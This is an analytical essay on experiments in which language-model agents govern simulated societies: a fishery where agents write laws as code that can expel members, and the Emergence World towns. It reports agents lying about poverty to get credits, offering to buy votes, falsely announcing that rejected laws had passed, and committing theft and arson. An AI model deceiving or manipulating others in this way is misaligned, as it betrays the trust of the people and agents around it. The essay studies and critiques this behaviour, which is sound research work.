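The deliberating groups in Niranjani, Kumar and Tan's experiment set penalties but had no official to collect them. Gregory Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, published in September 2026, introduces a simulation in which agents can enforce their rules. In GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents share a lake and pass rules that run as code, so they can cap catches, collect taxes and expel one another. In the hardest version, the lake's yield is too small for all five.

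### The fishery before it had laws

The lake comes from GovSim, which *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced to test whether language models can share a resource without destroying it. Faulkner and colleagues later added elections to this 100-ton fishery, but the original has five agents, all running on the same model, and its fish always double after the monthly catch. Each agent can therefore take 10 tons a month indefinitely. The fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. The paper tested 15 models on the fishery and two equivalent scenarios. Agents running on GPT-4o, the best model, sustained the resource for the full twelve months in 53% of runs, while many smaller models used it up in the first month. GovSim had no votes or laws, but conversation helped the agents conserve the resource. Groups that couldn't talk overused it by about 22%.

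Survival improved when each agent's memory included a sentence about what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that smaller models needed this sentence and larger ones didn't. But *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio and colleagues, 2026) found that some recent small models can sustain the lake. It also found that most of the sentence's benefit came from the number in it, rather than from the moral principle of asking what would happen if everyone did the same.

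### From a Python function to a law

In GovSim-SelfGovern, each agent can respond to the round's discussion by proposing a law, amending or repealing an existing one, or passing. A law is a function in the programming language Python that changes the state of the world. A simple catch limit might look like this:

```
def fishing_limit(world):
    for agent in world.agents:
        agent.catch_cap = 10
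    return world
```

Laws can also move fish between agents' accounts and a common treasury, change the penalty for exceeding a cap, or set an agent's "active" status to false, which removes it from the game.

The simulator first tests the draft on a copy of the world, and the author can fix a faulty draft up to twice. The ballot then shows the law's name, its author, a one-sentence summary and a list of immediate effects, such as "Kate: REMOVED from the game", but not the code. If a majority votes yes, the law runs at the start of every later round until the agents repeal it.

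Other systems put a translator between the agreement and the code. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had two agents on a coloured board negotiate who would pay for whose moves. In one version, a judge model turns the deal into a structured contract that the game executes, and an agent that can't pay what it promised scores zero. In another, the judge rereads the negotiation before each move and decides whether the deal covers that move. In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) plan a clerk that turns approved norms into contract code, but they have so far published only hypotheses, not results. Rehm argues that such translators lose or distort proposals, and that whoever builds one decides which institutions are possible. His agents write the code themselves, although voters still depend on a model's summary of it.

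A law written as code can pass its preview and still fail later. One group passed a law to top up the accounts of poor agents but forgot to take the money out of the treasury. The preview didn't reveal the mistake because no agent was poor at the time. The simulator doesn't allow laws to create resources, so it would cancel the payment whenever an agent needed it.

### How many agents the lake can feed

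The stock follows one equation:

next stock = min(capacity, 2 × (stock − total catch))

The largest catch that the agents can repeat indefinitely is therefore half the capacity. Each agent needs 7 fish per round to survive, so five agents need 35. All games start with a full lake and a capacity of 100. The capacity then either stays the same or falls by up to 15 per round to a lower level.

| Regime | Final capacity | Repeatable catch | Agents it can feed |
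|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 | 50 | All five, with 15 fish to spare |
| Duress | 65 | 32.5 | Four, with 4.5 fish to spare |
| Fatal scarcity | 56 | 28 | Exactly four |

Under duress, all five agents can still survive the twelve rounds if they save part of the early surplus. Fatal scarcity is clearest in Rehm's separate ballot tests, which describe a lake with a capacity of 56 from the start. The agents can take at most 28 fish in each of the first eleven rounds and all 56 in the last, or 364 in total. That is enough for four agents, who need 336, but not for five, who need 420. The live game is slightly less severe because its lake starts at 100, which postpones the shortage by several rounds.

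### Survival with and without laws

Rehm ran eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba's Qwen family and Mistral, all smaller or older than the leading models of autumn 2026. Each condition had 40 runs, five per model. His main measure was *intact survival*, the share of runs that reached round twelve without anyone starving.

Under abundance, self-government raised intact survival from 21 of 40 runs (52.5%) to 30 of 40 (75.0%). The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if laws made no difference, is .035. It rises to .211 after correction for the number of comparisons in the study, so the improvement may be due to chance.

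The results for individual models suggest that laws helped in more than one way. Without laws, groups running on Claude Haiku 4.5 emptied the lake in fewer than three rounds on average. With laws, four of their five runs succeeded. The two Qwen models seldom overfished even without laws, but some of their agents starved while others ate well. With laws, their intact survival rose from 60% to 100% as inequality almost disappeared. Mistral Large 3's agents hardly ever overfished, with or without laws, yet on average fewer than two of the five survived to the end. The others starved even though the lake could have fed them all.

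Self-government made no significant difference when fish were scarce. Intact survival under duress was 5% both with and without laws. Under fatal scarcity, it was zero without laws and 2.5% (a single run) with them. Rehm then tested three changes to the fatal-scarcity game: extended reasoning, in which the model works through the problem before answering; a dictator who makes the laws alone; and a treasury that starts with 100 fish. The survivor figures below are averages of his results for each model.

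| Condition under fatal scarcity | Intact survival | Average survivors out of five | Laws passed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No laws | 0% | 0.45 | None |
| Majority vote | 2.5% | 0.45 | 3.7 |
| Dictator | 15.0% | 0.48 | 3.3 |
| Majority vote with extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.83 | 10.6 |
| Majority vote with a treasury | 27.5% | 1.40 | 5.0 |

"Intact" is a misleading name, because an expelled agent doesn't count as starved. In the one successful run under ordinary majority voting, the group expelled four of its five members. Intact survival was the same with extended reasoning as with the treasury, but far more agents were still in the game at the end with the treasury.

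The treasury works by covering the agents' shortfall. Once capacity has fallen to 56, five agents are 7 fish short each round, and 100 fish would cover that gap for 14 rounds. With a treasury, laws that could expel someone fell from 23% of proposals to 6%. But the agents still had to pass a law that distributed the fish, and only three of the eight models had any intact runs. Groups running on GPT-5.4 Mini collapsed in the seventh round, as they had without a treasury.

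Extended reasoning raised the share of proposals that passed from 24% to 62%. Five models did better with it, but Qwen 3.5 Flash lasted about three rounds instead of about ten.

The dictator, one of the five agents, put all of its proposals into law, including 32 that could expel members, but no law could expel the dictator. Almost all of the improvement came from one model, Qwen 3.5 122B, which succeeded in four of five runs, compared with none of five under majority vote. Rehm points out that dictators also passed fewer laws than the reasoning groups, so the experiment can't show whether the improvement came from concentrating power or from passing fewer laws.

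A dictator who writes the laws seems less dangerous than one who can take the resource directly. Rehm's dictator gets no larger catch than anyone else unless it writes a law that grants one. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) describes a similar game in which groups of four equals running on GPT-5, o3 or GPT-4o preserved the resource in every run. When Borah made one agent a king, who moves last and can take everything that is left, GPT-4o groups still survived every time, but o3 groups survived in only two of five runs and GPT-5 groups in none.

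### What the agents could still choose

In Faulkner and colleagues' version of this fishery, elected leaders could only recommend a quota. In GovSim-SelfGovern, agents cannot disobey a tax, a transfer or an expulsion. They can try to exceed a catch cap, but by default the simulator takes back all of the excess. A law can lower that penalty, which would make cheating profitable. Agents otherwise choose how much to catch below the cap, what to say, what to propose and how to vote.

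The designer set the majority rule, the ballot and the list of things a law can change, and the agents can't amend any of these. The simulator also raises any cap that would leave an agent with less than it needs to survive. The caps for five agents without savings must therefore add up to at least 35, but the lake can replace only 28. Unless the group has fish in store, only a law that removes an agent can close that gap, so this safeguard does much to turn a food shortage into a vote on expulsion.

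Rehm's *overshoot* figure is the share of rounds in which the group catches more than half the lake's capacity. Averaged over the eight models, laws hardly changed it:

| Regime | Overshoot without laws | Overshoot with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 21% | 20% |
| Duress | 60% | 53% |
| Fatal scarcity | 54% | 58% |

Overshoot reflects poor restraint under abundance, where 35 fish are enough for everyone and the group can take 50, but it mostly reflects hunger under fatal scarcity. In an abundant lake without laws, for example, GPT-5.4 Mini's groups caught 70% of the repeatable total of 600 fish, in equal shares, which is 7 per agent per round. When capacity is 56, the same catch of 35 leaves 21 fish, which double to 42. The next catch leaves 7, which double to 14, enough for two agents. The model's groups did collapse in round seven in every fatal-scarcity run without laws, with an overshoot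 of 43%. This is what would happen if nobody took more than they needed to live, and any agent that took less would have starved sooner.

### Laws that expel and voters who refuse

The agents saw that the group was too large. Across the three regimes, 16.9% of the proposals under ordinary majority voting would have immediately expelled agents identified on the ballot. Only 6 of these 366 proposals (1.6%) passed, compared with 35% of proposals for catch caps. Agents drafted laws that could shrink the group, then voted almost all of them down, a pattern Rehm calls a ratification bottleneck.

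Almost all expulsion laws are written as general rules, such as removing whoever has caught least, and the names of the agents to be expelled appear only in a preview, when the simulator runs the draft. Under scarcity and without extended reasoning, agents voted for their own expulsion bills 66% of the time when the preview named only others, and 19% of the time when it named the bill's own author.

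Majority voting makes large expulsions especially difficult. A bill to remove three of five agents benefits only two, so at least one of its victims must vote for it. Under fatal scarcity, 91 of the 118 bills that named victims would have removed two or more agents. But self-interest explains only part of the votes. Intended victims voted yes 6% of the time, and agents who would have stayed and had more fish voted yes only 18% of the time. They may have been unwilling to harm the others, and may also have thought the bills excessive, since a lake in good condition could feed four agents.

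Only one mass expulsion passed. Three of the four agents it expelled voted for it, including the one who wrote it. A comment in the code describes the selection as a "fair lottery", but the program sorts agents by how long they have been in the game and keeps the newest. All five had presumably been in the game equally long, and Python leaves ties in their original order. John, who was first on the list, stayed. The ballot listed the four agents to be expelled but not the sorting rule, so voters could not check how the four had been chosen.

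It is uncertain how many communities the rejected laws would have saved. All 7 runs that first removed a member in the first three rounds succeeded, compared with 1 of the 6 that first did so in round six or later. Rehm warns that the groups that acted early may have been healthier anyway. The dictators could expel members at will and still failed in 85% of runs, which also weakens the case for blaming the vote.

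### A removal that comes later

Some expulsion laws take effect only under a condition, such as the fish stock falling below a certain level. If the condition isn't met on the day of the vote, the preview shows no removal. In the ordinary games, 7% of these deferred laws passed, a higher rate than for laws with named victims.

To study the difference in a controlled test, Rehm edited a law that one group had passed. When stock falls below a threshold, the law caps everyone's catch, then expels any agent whose last catch and savings fall short of 7 fish. In every test ballot, one agent had caught 5 fish and the others 7, so the law always selects the agent who caught 5. In one version, the stock threshold is just above the current stock, so the expulsion happens immediately and the ballot names the victim. In the other, the threshold is 10 fish, so the law does not take effect yet. The first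 version passed 8.3% of the time and the second 54.7%.

In the deferred condition, two thirds of voters' written reasons mentioned the expulsion in their own words, so voters had not simply missed it. The share rose to 80% when Rehm replaced the summary with the full code. Seeing the code lowered approval of both the immediate and deferred versions, but the deferred one still passed about eight times as often. Models also differed greatly. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected the immediate expulsion on all 60 ballots and approved the deferred one on all 60, whereas GPT-5.4 Nano rejected nearly everything.

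A follow-up separated the victim's name from the timing:

| | Victim unnamed | Victim named |
|---|---|---|
| Expelled now | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Expelled if stock falls to 10 | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Timing had a larger effect than naming the victim, which mattered mainly when the victim was the voter. Naming the voter as the future victim cut approval of a deferred expulsion from 54% to 15%, while naming another agent cut it only from 56% to 51%.

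Rehm presents this as evidence that the form of a choice matters more than the harm, but deferral also changes the policy. An immediate expulsion is certain, and in an abundant lake it is pointless. A deferred one happens only if the stock falls to 10 fish, enough to feed one agent. In the full games, only 24 of 66 enacted deferred laws were followed by a removal. A voter could consistently reject the immediate law and accept the deferred one as an emergency measure. Rehm also tested a harmless version of each law, which protects the selected agent instead of expelling it. Deferral raised its approval only from 60% to 63%, so voters don't favour deferred laws in general. They could still be discounting a harm that is unlikely to occur. To rule this out, a ballot would need to offer an expulsion that is certain to take place two rounds later.

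### Notes that change the vote

Another set of ballots kept the law the same and varied a short note at the top of the prompt. The law removed one agent, either the voter or a peer, and the voter had no memory of earlier play. Combining these conditions with three levels of scarcity, eight models, two reasoning modes and five repetitions gave 5,760 ballots.

| Note in the prompt | Accepts own removal, fatal scarcity | Accepts own removal, all regimes | Accepts a peer's removal, all regimes |
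|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8% | 15.0% | 50.0% |
| Duty to the community | 91.2% | 51.2% | 56.2% |
| Self-interest | 2.5% | 0.8% | 62.9% |
| The removed agent will not survive | 22.5% | 7.9% | 39.6% |
| Removal requires due process | 13.8% | 5.0% | 22.5% |

In Rehm's paper, agents' acceptance of their own removal was 2.5% when the prompt included a selfish note and 91% when it included a communal one. Compared with no note, the communal note added 57 percentage points and the selfish one subtracted 31. In the abstract, Rehm attributes the change from 2.5% to 91% to "a single sentence of framing", but the published prompts use two opposing notes, each four sentences long.

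Both notes are also close to voting instructions. The communal note praises members who enact hard rules and promises that the community's survival will reward personal sacrifice. The selfish note warns agents to be sceptical of proposals that would remove them. Rehm accepts that the communal result is an upper limit on the effect of framing. The notes' influence is not very surprising, but the agents didn't follow them blindly. Under abundance, where leaving the lake would save nobody, the communal note had almost no effect on their willingness to leave.

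The due-process note reduced support for removing a peer by 28 points, while the statement that the removed agent would die reduced it by 10. Rehm finds it surprising that the due-process note had the larger effect. A simpler explanation is that the voters who rejected the bill were applying a rule they had just read. The due-process note allows an expulsion only after a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning, and the bill met none of these conditions. The death note contains no rule against the expulsion, so voters who read it had to weigh one life against the group's survival.

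The models reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots in every condition. They only had to say whether they saw any morally relevant cost, and it is easy to say yes when a law removes somebody. Their answers show that they noticed the harm, but not how much weight they gave it.

### Five voters and one lake

The ballot totals overstate the amount of independent evidence. In standard mode, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 gave the same vote in all five repetitions of every prompt about the fixed law, so five ballots from either model on a prompt carry little more information than one. Each set of tests also uses a single law. The edited emergency law expels an agent for having too little, and voters might respond differently to a law that expels agents for overfishing, which would serve a different purpose. In *Restitution Over Deterrence*, where the problem was a greedy outsider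 and not a shortage, ejecting the offender worked less well than returning its catch to the lake.

The full games cover only one resource and groups of five, with five runs per model in each condition. Group size could strongly affect the ratification bottleneck. In a group of five, a bill to expel even one member threatens a fifth of the voters. In a group of 100, the same bill would threaten 1% of them, and the targeted member's vote would rarely decide the result. If the bottleneck comes mainly from agents protecting themselves, it should shrink as groups grow, as long as bills remove only a few members at a time, but it should persist if it comes from the remaining members' reluctance to expel others.

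## Five towns with the same starting constitution and different models

Emergence World gives agents more to do than Rehm's fishing groups, which had one lake and a short list of things a law could change. Ten agents live in a town for fifteen days of real time, with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools for writing, trading, stealing, burning buildings and making laws. In spring 2026, the New York company Emergence AI ran five of these towns with the same roles, resources and starting constitution. Four ran on a single model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four models.

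Akkil and colleagues report that the Claude town added 32 articles to its constitution, while the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns added none. The effect of the new articles is much less clear. The Claude town had no recorded crimes, but nobody has shown that its laws were the reason, and the Gemini town passed 12 articles while its agents committed about 45 crimes a day.

### A constitution without a criminal code

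The starting constitution has five articles. The first allows amendments and sets the 70% threshold. The proposer automatically counts as a yes vote, and a proposal fails as soon as it can no longer reach the threshold. The second requires agents to take part in public life and use independent judgment when voting. The third makes equality depend on contribution and requires evidence for any claim of progress. The fourth lets agents rename or redefine themselves but keeps them accountable for what they did before. The fifth covers ComputeCredits, the town's currency.

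Agents could not easily comply with all of these rules, because silence is a violation of civic duty under Article 2 but is "permitted" under Article 3.

None of the constitution's five articles forbids violence, theft or arson. Those prohibitions are in the agents' prompts and tool descriptions, along with some temptation to break them. Agents have to maintain a score called Influence, and the prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to raise it, but also labels physical violence criminal. The arson tool's description reserves it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Akkil and colleagues included these tools to create moral dilemmas, so some crime was to be expected.

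Neither the five articles nor the published prompt forbids lying, although Akkil and colleagues list deception among the explicit prohibitions. They also define it as a "soft violation" that breaks no explicit rule. According to ThePrint, an Indian news site, the company stresses in its video about the experiment that the agents had clear rules against crime and broke all of them, which is fair for theft and arson but not for lying.

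### Which proposals change the world

The Town Hall Administrator, the system agent that carries out passed proposals, can register a new tool, create or remove an agent, redistribute credits or change important simulation settings. These changes work like executable rules, whereas a new constitutional article is usually only a text rule.

Almost all the lawmaking that Akkil and colleagues count was of the second kind. The five towns adopted 59 articles but only two new tools. Agents in the Claude town used a "phase transition scanner" six times, and agents in the mixed town used an audit tool three times. To add a tool, residents had to pass a proposal, write the code and get a separate reviewing agent to approve it.

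No town gained a resident. In the mixed town, after most of the agents had died, the survivors voted to create a new agent called Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented. The survivors adopted a welcome protocol and two of them published a letter to Lux, but Lux never appeared. A proposal marked "implemented" therefore may not have changed anything in the simulator.

The failure also affects the audit of dishonesty, in which Akkil and colleagues count a claim about Lux as misinformation because no agent named Lux existed. If an agent made the claim after the town hall marked the proposal as implemented, it was repeating the official record.

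### How the towns voted

| Town | New articles | Share of votes in favour | Crimes | Survivors out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 32 | 98% | 0 | 10 |
| Mixed | 15 | Around 55% | 352 or 237 | 3 |
| Gemini | 12 | 55–85% | 683 | 10 |
| Grok | 0 | 55–85%, on few proposals | 183 | 0, within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | No votes cast | 2 | 0, within seven days |

Residents of the Claude town cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, or 5.7 per proposal. With ten residents, a proposal needs seven supporters. The proposer counts automatically as one, so the proposal passes as soon as six others vote yes. In the examples from the town's first day, each proposal got six votes and took effect. An average of 5.7 is therefore close to the most that an unopposed proposal could collect. It equals 64% of the nine residents who could vote each time, but that figure is misleading as a measure of turnout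 because the other three may have been either uninterested or too late.

Early closing can also hide dissent. If three residents opposed a law but reached the town hall after the sixth yes, the vote would be recorded as unanimous. This probably didn't happen often, because opponents would sometimes have arrived early. If a fifth of the residents had opposed the typical proposal and voted in random order, about a fifth of the recorded votes would have been against, but only about seven of the 332 were. In their announcement of the results, Akkil and colleagues call this a "rubber-stamp dynamic", which seems right. It arose even though the prompt includes instructions to weigh pros and cons and not to vote for everything.

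Proposals could fail even though the voting was nearly unanimous. In the Fortune article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, Angelo (2026) counts all 332 votes as votes in favour, but 98% of 332 is about 325. If the total excludes the proposers' automatic votes, 325 votes could pass at most 54 proposals. Defeating a proposal takes four votes against, so the few opposing votes could have defeated only one or two. Any others that didn't pass must have lapsed or stalled.

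The same rules affect comparisons between towns, because an unopposed proposal closes after six votes while a closely contested one can need all nine. A divided town will therefore record more votes per proposal even if its residents are no more willing to vote. The mixed town cast the most votes and had the lowest approval rate among towns that voted. After deaths left it with three residents, the 70% threshold rounded up to all three, so each survivor presumably had a veto.

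The laws often followed the agents' prompts. On the first day in the Claude town, Flora, the resource strategist, proposed an "Inaction Tax" on stagnant agents. Flora's persona calls for an economy that punishes inaction, and Article 3 describes stagnation as a breach of the social contract. Anchor's standard for testable research claims likewise extends Article 3's demand for evidence. But Flora and Anchor had the same personas in every town, and only the Claude town turned them into a long legal code. It adopted twelve measures within a day, while the Grok town added no articles in four days, so the Grok town's early collapse does not fully explain why it added none.

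Press accounts overstate how much legislation the two failed towns passed. Riethmüller, in *Research simulation*, writes that the GPT-5-mini agents enacted two laws and that the Grok agents "diligently enacted laws". The GPT-5-mini agents submitted proposals, but nobody voted on them, so none could have passed. The Grok agents voted on a few proposals but added nothing to their constitution.

### Crime and lawmaking at the same time

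Akkil and colleagues count successful punches, thefts and acts of arson as crimes. The Gemini town's total rose almost in a straight line for the whole run, while its agents kept voting at what the researchers consider a healthy level of agreement. The 12 new articles didn't stop the crime. They might have kept it from rising faster, but we can't tell because every town could legislate.

The Gemini town could also have used a stronger remedy, a vote to remove an agent, but it never removed anyone, despite 683 crimes. We know this because all ten of its agents were alive at the end and no town created new ones. Agents can die only by running out of energy or by such a vote. Rehm's agents were similarly reluctant to expel one another, although their problem was hunger.

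Crime does not explain which towns survived, either. The Gemini town had 683 crimes over 150 agent-days, or 4.6 per agent per day. The Grok town had 183 over at most 40 agent-days, about the same rate. Since punches don't kill, the Grok agents most likely ran out of energy. They each began with only three credits to spend on recharging, which they could do only at home. Theft and arson could have made recharging harder, but so could poor planning, which seems to have been enough to kill the GPT-5-mini agents in a town with hardly any crime.

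Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that the number of articles does not measure compliance. For example, they report that the town hall implemented the Inaction Tax, but not whether anyone paid it. By the end, the Gini index of inequality was 0.48 in the Claude town and 0.51 in the Gemini town. With ten agents, a change in one agent's wealth could account for a difference that small.

### False poverty in the Claude town

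The Claude town had the most verified deception. In 18 cases, an agent asked others for credits on false grounds. Typically, the agent said it had no credits and would shut down, when the ledger showed that it still had some. The prompt displays an agent's balance at every turn, so these were probably not honest mistakes.

Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify all 70,489 logged actions to find such cases. They then checked every flagged action against the ledger and other records. The check was necessary because the classifier had flagged several true complaints about theft and arson as fabrications. In the mixed town, the check confirmed 12 of 28 flags.

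The flag counts make the Claude town look worse against the other towns than it was. The classifier counted one plea sent to five neighbours as five violations. All 29 of the Claude town's flags came from about six episodes, and 11 came from declared experiments, in which agents knowingly spread false claims to see how others would react. The Claude town also had ten living agents for the full fifteen days, so its 18 false pleas amount to 0.12 per agent per day, compared with at least 0.10 for the Grok town's four.

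One of the Grok cases may not have been an ordinary lie. Mira, an agent in the Grok town, held about 15 credits while announcing that its energy was at zero, that it was dying and that it needed one credit. It never recharged. An agent that doesn't recharge really is dying, so Mira may have failed to use its money rather than invented an emergency.

The experiments are a rare sign that an article influenced behaviour. Akkil and colleagues note that the Claude town's articles on falsifiability rewarded tests of this kind. These articles were meant to make public claims more reliable, but they may have given agents a reason to publish false ones.

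### Votes for sale

Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes to harm or pressure someone, but almost none of these deals went through. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could verify two trades involving votes. In the Grok town, Flora and Genome voted for each other's proposals without payment. In the mixed town, an agent received credits for a vote but returned them, saying that "the Signal is not for sale". No agent in any town completed a bribe.

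In some of the Grok agents' failed vote-buying deals the buyer never paid, and in others the seller voted the other way, so the failures are weak evidence of integrity. The agents had no way to make a bargain binding, had few credits to offer and lived only four days. The Claude agents in the mixed town also offered credits for votes. The classifier had flagged four of their messages as deception, but the offers were honest.

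False statements about the law were rarer but potentially more harmful. In the mixed town, Flora announced that "Article 15 is ACTIVE" after the town had rejected it. Thirty-seven hours after another proposal was rejected, a different agent claimed it had passed, even though that agent had voted on it. Because residents must visit the town hall to read the constitution, such announcements could change what others believe the law is.

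### Two crime totals for the mixed town

In their announcement, Akkil and colleagues report 352 crimes in the mixed town, and most press accounts repeat that figure. In their paper, they list 237 violations by agent, made up of 55 acts of arson, 24 thefts and 158 others. They do not explain why the two totals differ.

Intimidation is one possible cause. The paper's definition of crime excludes it, but the description of the crime measure in Akkil and colleagues' code repository includes it. This explanation is uncertain because the breakdown of 237 already contains at least one act of intimidation. The number of fires is also uncertain. The breakdown attributes 28 to Flora, while a case history in the same paper attributes 56 to Flora. Adding another 28 fires would bring the total only to 265.

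The towns rank in the same order with either total. Flora and Mira, both running on Gemini, account for 216 of the 237 violations (91%), so the total is a misleading measure of how the whole town behaved.

The count levelled off late in the run. Akkil and colleagues report in their announcement that seven of the ten agents had died, which is a simpler explanation than the one they suggest in the paper, that the town may have developed some internal restraint.

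### Do agents pick up their neighbours' habits?

Akkil and colleagues argue that safety depends on the society around an agent as well as on its model, an effect they call *normative drift*. As evidence, they compare how often each model's agents broke the rules in their own town and in the mixed one.

| Model | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|
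| Gemini | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude | 0 | 0.04 |

The Claude result has attracted the most attention. In the announcement, Akkil and colleagues write that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics" alongside other models and suggest that safe agents can learn unsafe norms. The whole change in behavior consists of three actions by one Claude agent, Kade. Flora had burned Kade's home and had burned the library twice. On the tenth day Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. The other Claude agent, Lovely, committed no violations.

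This looks more like retaliation than a change of norms, since Kade's only victim was the agent that had burned Kade's home. Nobody burned Kade's home in the Claude town, so we can't tell how Kade would have responded there. The counts are also small, with three violations in 4,122 actions in the mixed town and none in 1,826 in the Claude town. At the mixed-town rate, Kade would average 1.3 violations in the Claude town and commit none about a quarter of the time.

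Grok's tenfold drop is much larger. Akkil and colleagues attribute it to restraint by the mixed town's low-violation majority, but elsewhere they describe that town as having a high-violation majority. The drop may also reflect which roles Grok played. Grok played all ten roles in the Grok town but only the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist in the mixed town. The Grok town's early violence involved Anchor, whose persona recommends "physical confrontations", and Flora, who is told to build loyalty or destabilise rivals. Gemini played both in the mixed town.

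Roles cannot fully explain the violations, because Anchor committed only three there. Another role, Kade, broke the rules in 3.6% of its actions when it ran on Grok in the Grok town, but in 0.07% when it ran on Claude in the mixed town. This suggests that the model matters a great deal, but the two Kades also had different neighbours.

In Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), Akkil describes a more direct form of influence, in which an agent that is hugged tends to hug others within the next hour, and crimes spread the same way. The first violence in the Grok town fits this account, when Blackbox punched Anchor and Anchor hit back within the minute. Grok agents might therefore commit fewer crimes among neighbours who don't hit back, even if their norms stay the same. Researchers could test this by changing the model behind one role and keeping the other nine agents the same.

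### Mira's vote to remove itself

Mira, the behaviour analyst, became the experiment's best-known agent by voting for its own removal. 虎嗅网's *AI社会实验* (2026), an account on a Chinese business site, places the vote in the mixed town. ThePrint describes Mira and Flora as romantic partners in that town who set fire to the town hall, a pier and an office tower as its government broke down. In the announcement, Akkil and colleagues report that Mira cast the deciding vote and described it in a diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Their technical paper does not cover the vote.

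In the project's repository, Akkil and colleagues list a governance vote as one of the two ways an agent can die, so Mira did not invent the power to remove an agent. Some reports nevertheless said that Mira had relied on an invented rule. *AI Bots Placed In Virtual Town For 2 Weeks Go Apesh\*t*, a reposted news story that cites Channel 4 News, says the agent voted for its own deletion "after hallucinating an entirely new rule".

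The report could still be partly true. None of the five starting articles gives grounds for removing an agent, so any grounds had to come from the residents. If they had voted for a rule on removal, it was a law like any other. But if Mira cited a rule that had never passed, as Flora did with Article 15, "hallucinating" would be a fair description. The text of the proposal would settle this, but the published account does not include it.

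The announcement calls Mira's removal voluntary self-termination, but it also needed other residents' votes. Because the threshold was 70%, Mira's vote could be decisive only if at least two thirds of the other residents had already backed the removal. Mira was also responsible for 102 of the mixed town's 237 recorded violations, so the town may have been expelling one of its two worst offenders, with Mira's consent.

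A single case like this is weak evidence of a new kind of behaviour. Rehm's agents also sometimes accepted their own removal, even without a note urging them to. Mira's prompt did set living and thriving as goals, so the vote went against an instruction. The diary entry is harder to interpret, because a model playing a character in a tragic situation can easily produce a tragic explanation.

### One run for each town

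Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times but report one representative run of each. They say the general outcome was the same every time while the numbers varied, but not by how much. This supports a broad contrast, such as the Claude town's stability and the Grok town's collapse, but not fine comparisons, such as 15 articles against 12. The researchers make no statistical claims about which model is best.

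Akkil and colleagues also chose inexpensive models, because ten agents running for fifteen days make many model calls, and they warn that flagship models might behave differently. The Grok model ran without reasoning. Claude Sonnet is a mid-range model, above Anthropic's smaller Haiku line, so the Claude town may have had an advantage over the towns running "mini" and "Flash" models.

Emergence AI has a commercial interest in the results. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, describes it in JDN's *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026) as a research laboratory focused on autonomous systems, mainly for businesses. The announcement ends with a call for formally verified safety architectures, and the company's press list, *Emergence coverage*, includes a section on "neuroformal" AI. A finding that models are unreliable on their own helps a company that sells additional controls. This makes outside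 checks more valuable, but it is no reason to dismiss the data.

There appear to have been no such checks by December 2026. The press list has 47 pieces about the first season, but none of the coverage cited here re-analyses the votes. Akkil and colleagues say in the paper that they are releasing their logs, but in June the repository still listed the full record of tool calls as "coming soon". That record could show who voted after which conversation, and whether anyone acted on the 32 Claude articles.

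A second season began on 29 June 2026. JDN reports that it kept the same characters and roles and added models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. It also introduced "black swan" events, unexpected shocks that test how a town responds. The season had seven towns, ran for sixteen days and exposed agents to phishing and false information, according to 华尔街见闻's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. In one scenario, agents accepted a false claim from other agents without checking it, then voted to "kill" another agent. The summary does not include which model the agents ran on, how many voted or how often this happened.

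## Institutions supplied by designers and institutions agents start themselves

The agents in Emergence World could propose almost any law, but the company had set the 70% threshold and built the town hall beforehand. In most of the other experiments, the designers also supply the institutions and the agents make decisions within them.

### Who supplied each part of a vote

The table shows who supplied the agenda, ballot, threshold, count, enactment and enforcement in each experiment so far. The agenda is the list of questions to be decided, and the ballot is the set of options in the wording voters see.

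| Experiment | Agenda | Ballot | Threshold and count | Enactment | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Sid | Designers, with agents' opinions | Designers' drafting model | Designers | Designers' model | None |
| LLM Economist elections | Designers | Workers as candidates | Designers | Designers | Designers' code |
| Law in Silico | Agents' lawsuits | No vote | No vote | Unelected legislator | Unelected judge |
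| Democracy-in-Silico | Designers' crises | Agents' bills | Designers | Designers | None described |
| NomicLaw | Designers' puzzles | Agents' drafts | Designers | None | None |
| Fishery with elected leaders | Designers | Candidates' agendas | Designers | Designers | Criticism only |
| Internal vs. External, deliberating groups | Agents, at fixed times | Agents' amendments | Designers | Designers | No official to collect penalties |
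| GovSim-SelfGovern | Agents | Agents' laws, in summary | Designers | Designers' simulator | Simulator, running agents' code |
| Emergence World | Agents | Agents' proposals | Designers | Designers' administrator | Software for some rules |

The designers supplied the threshold and the count in every experiment that had a vote. Agents had the most freedom over the ballot. In Emergence World they could also vote to amend the article that sets the 70% threshold.

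Residents of Emergence World's mixed town brought the charge and cast the votes that expelled Mira and Flora, using a voting threshold and a removal power supplied by the company. According to Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, other residents proposed removing the pair together. Flora voted against, Mira voted in favour, and the bill passed by four votes to one. Mira's vote was decisive because three votes out of five would have been only 60%, below the threshold. Removing two of the five residents left three, which matches the number of survivors the company reported.

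### One ruler out of nine robbers

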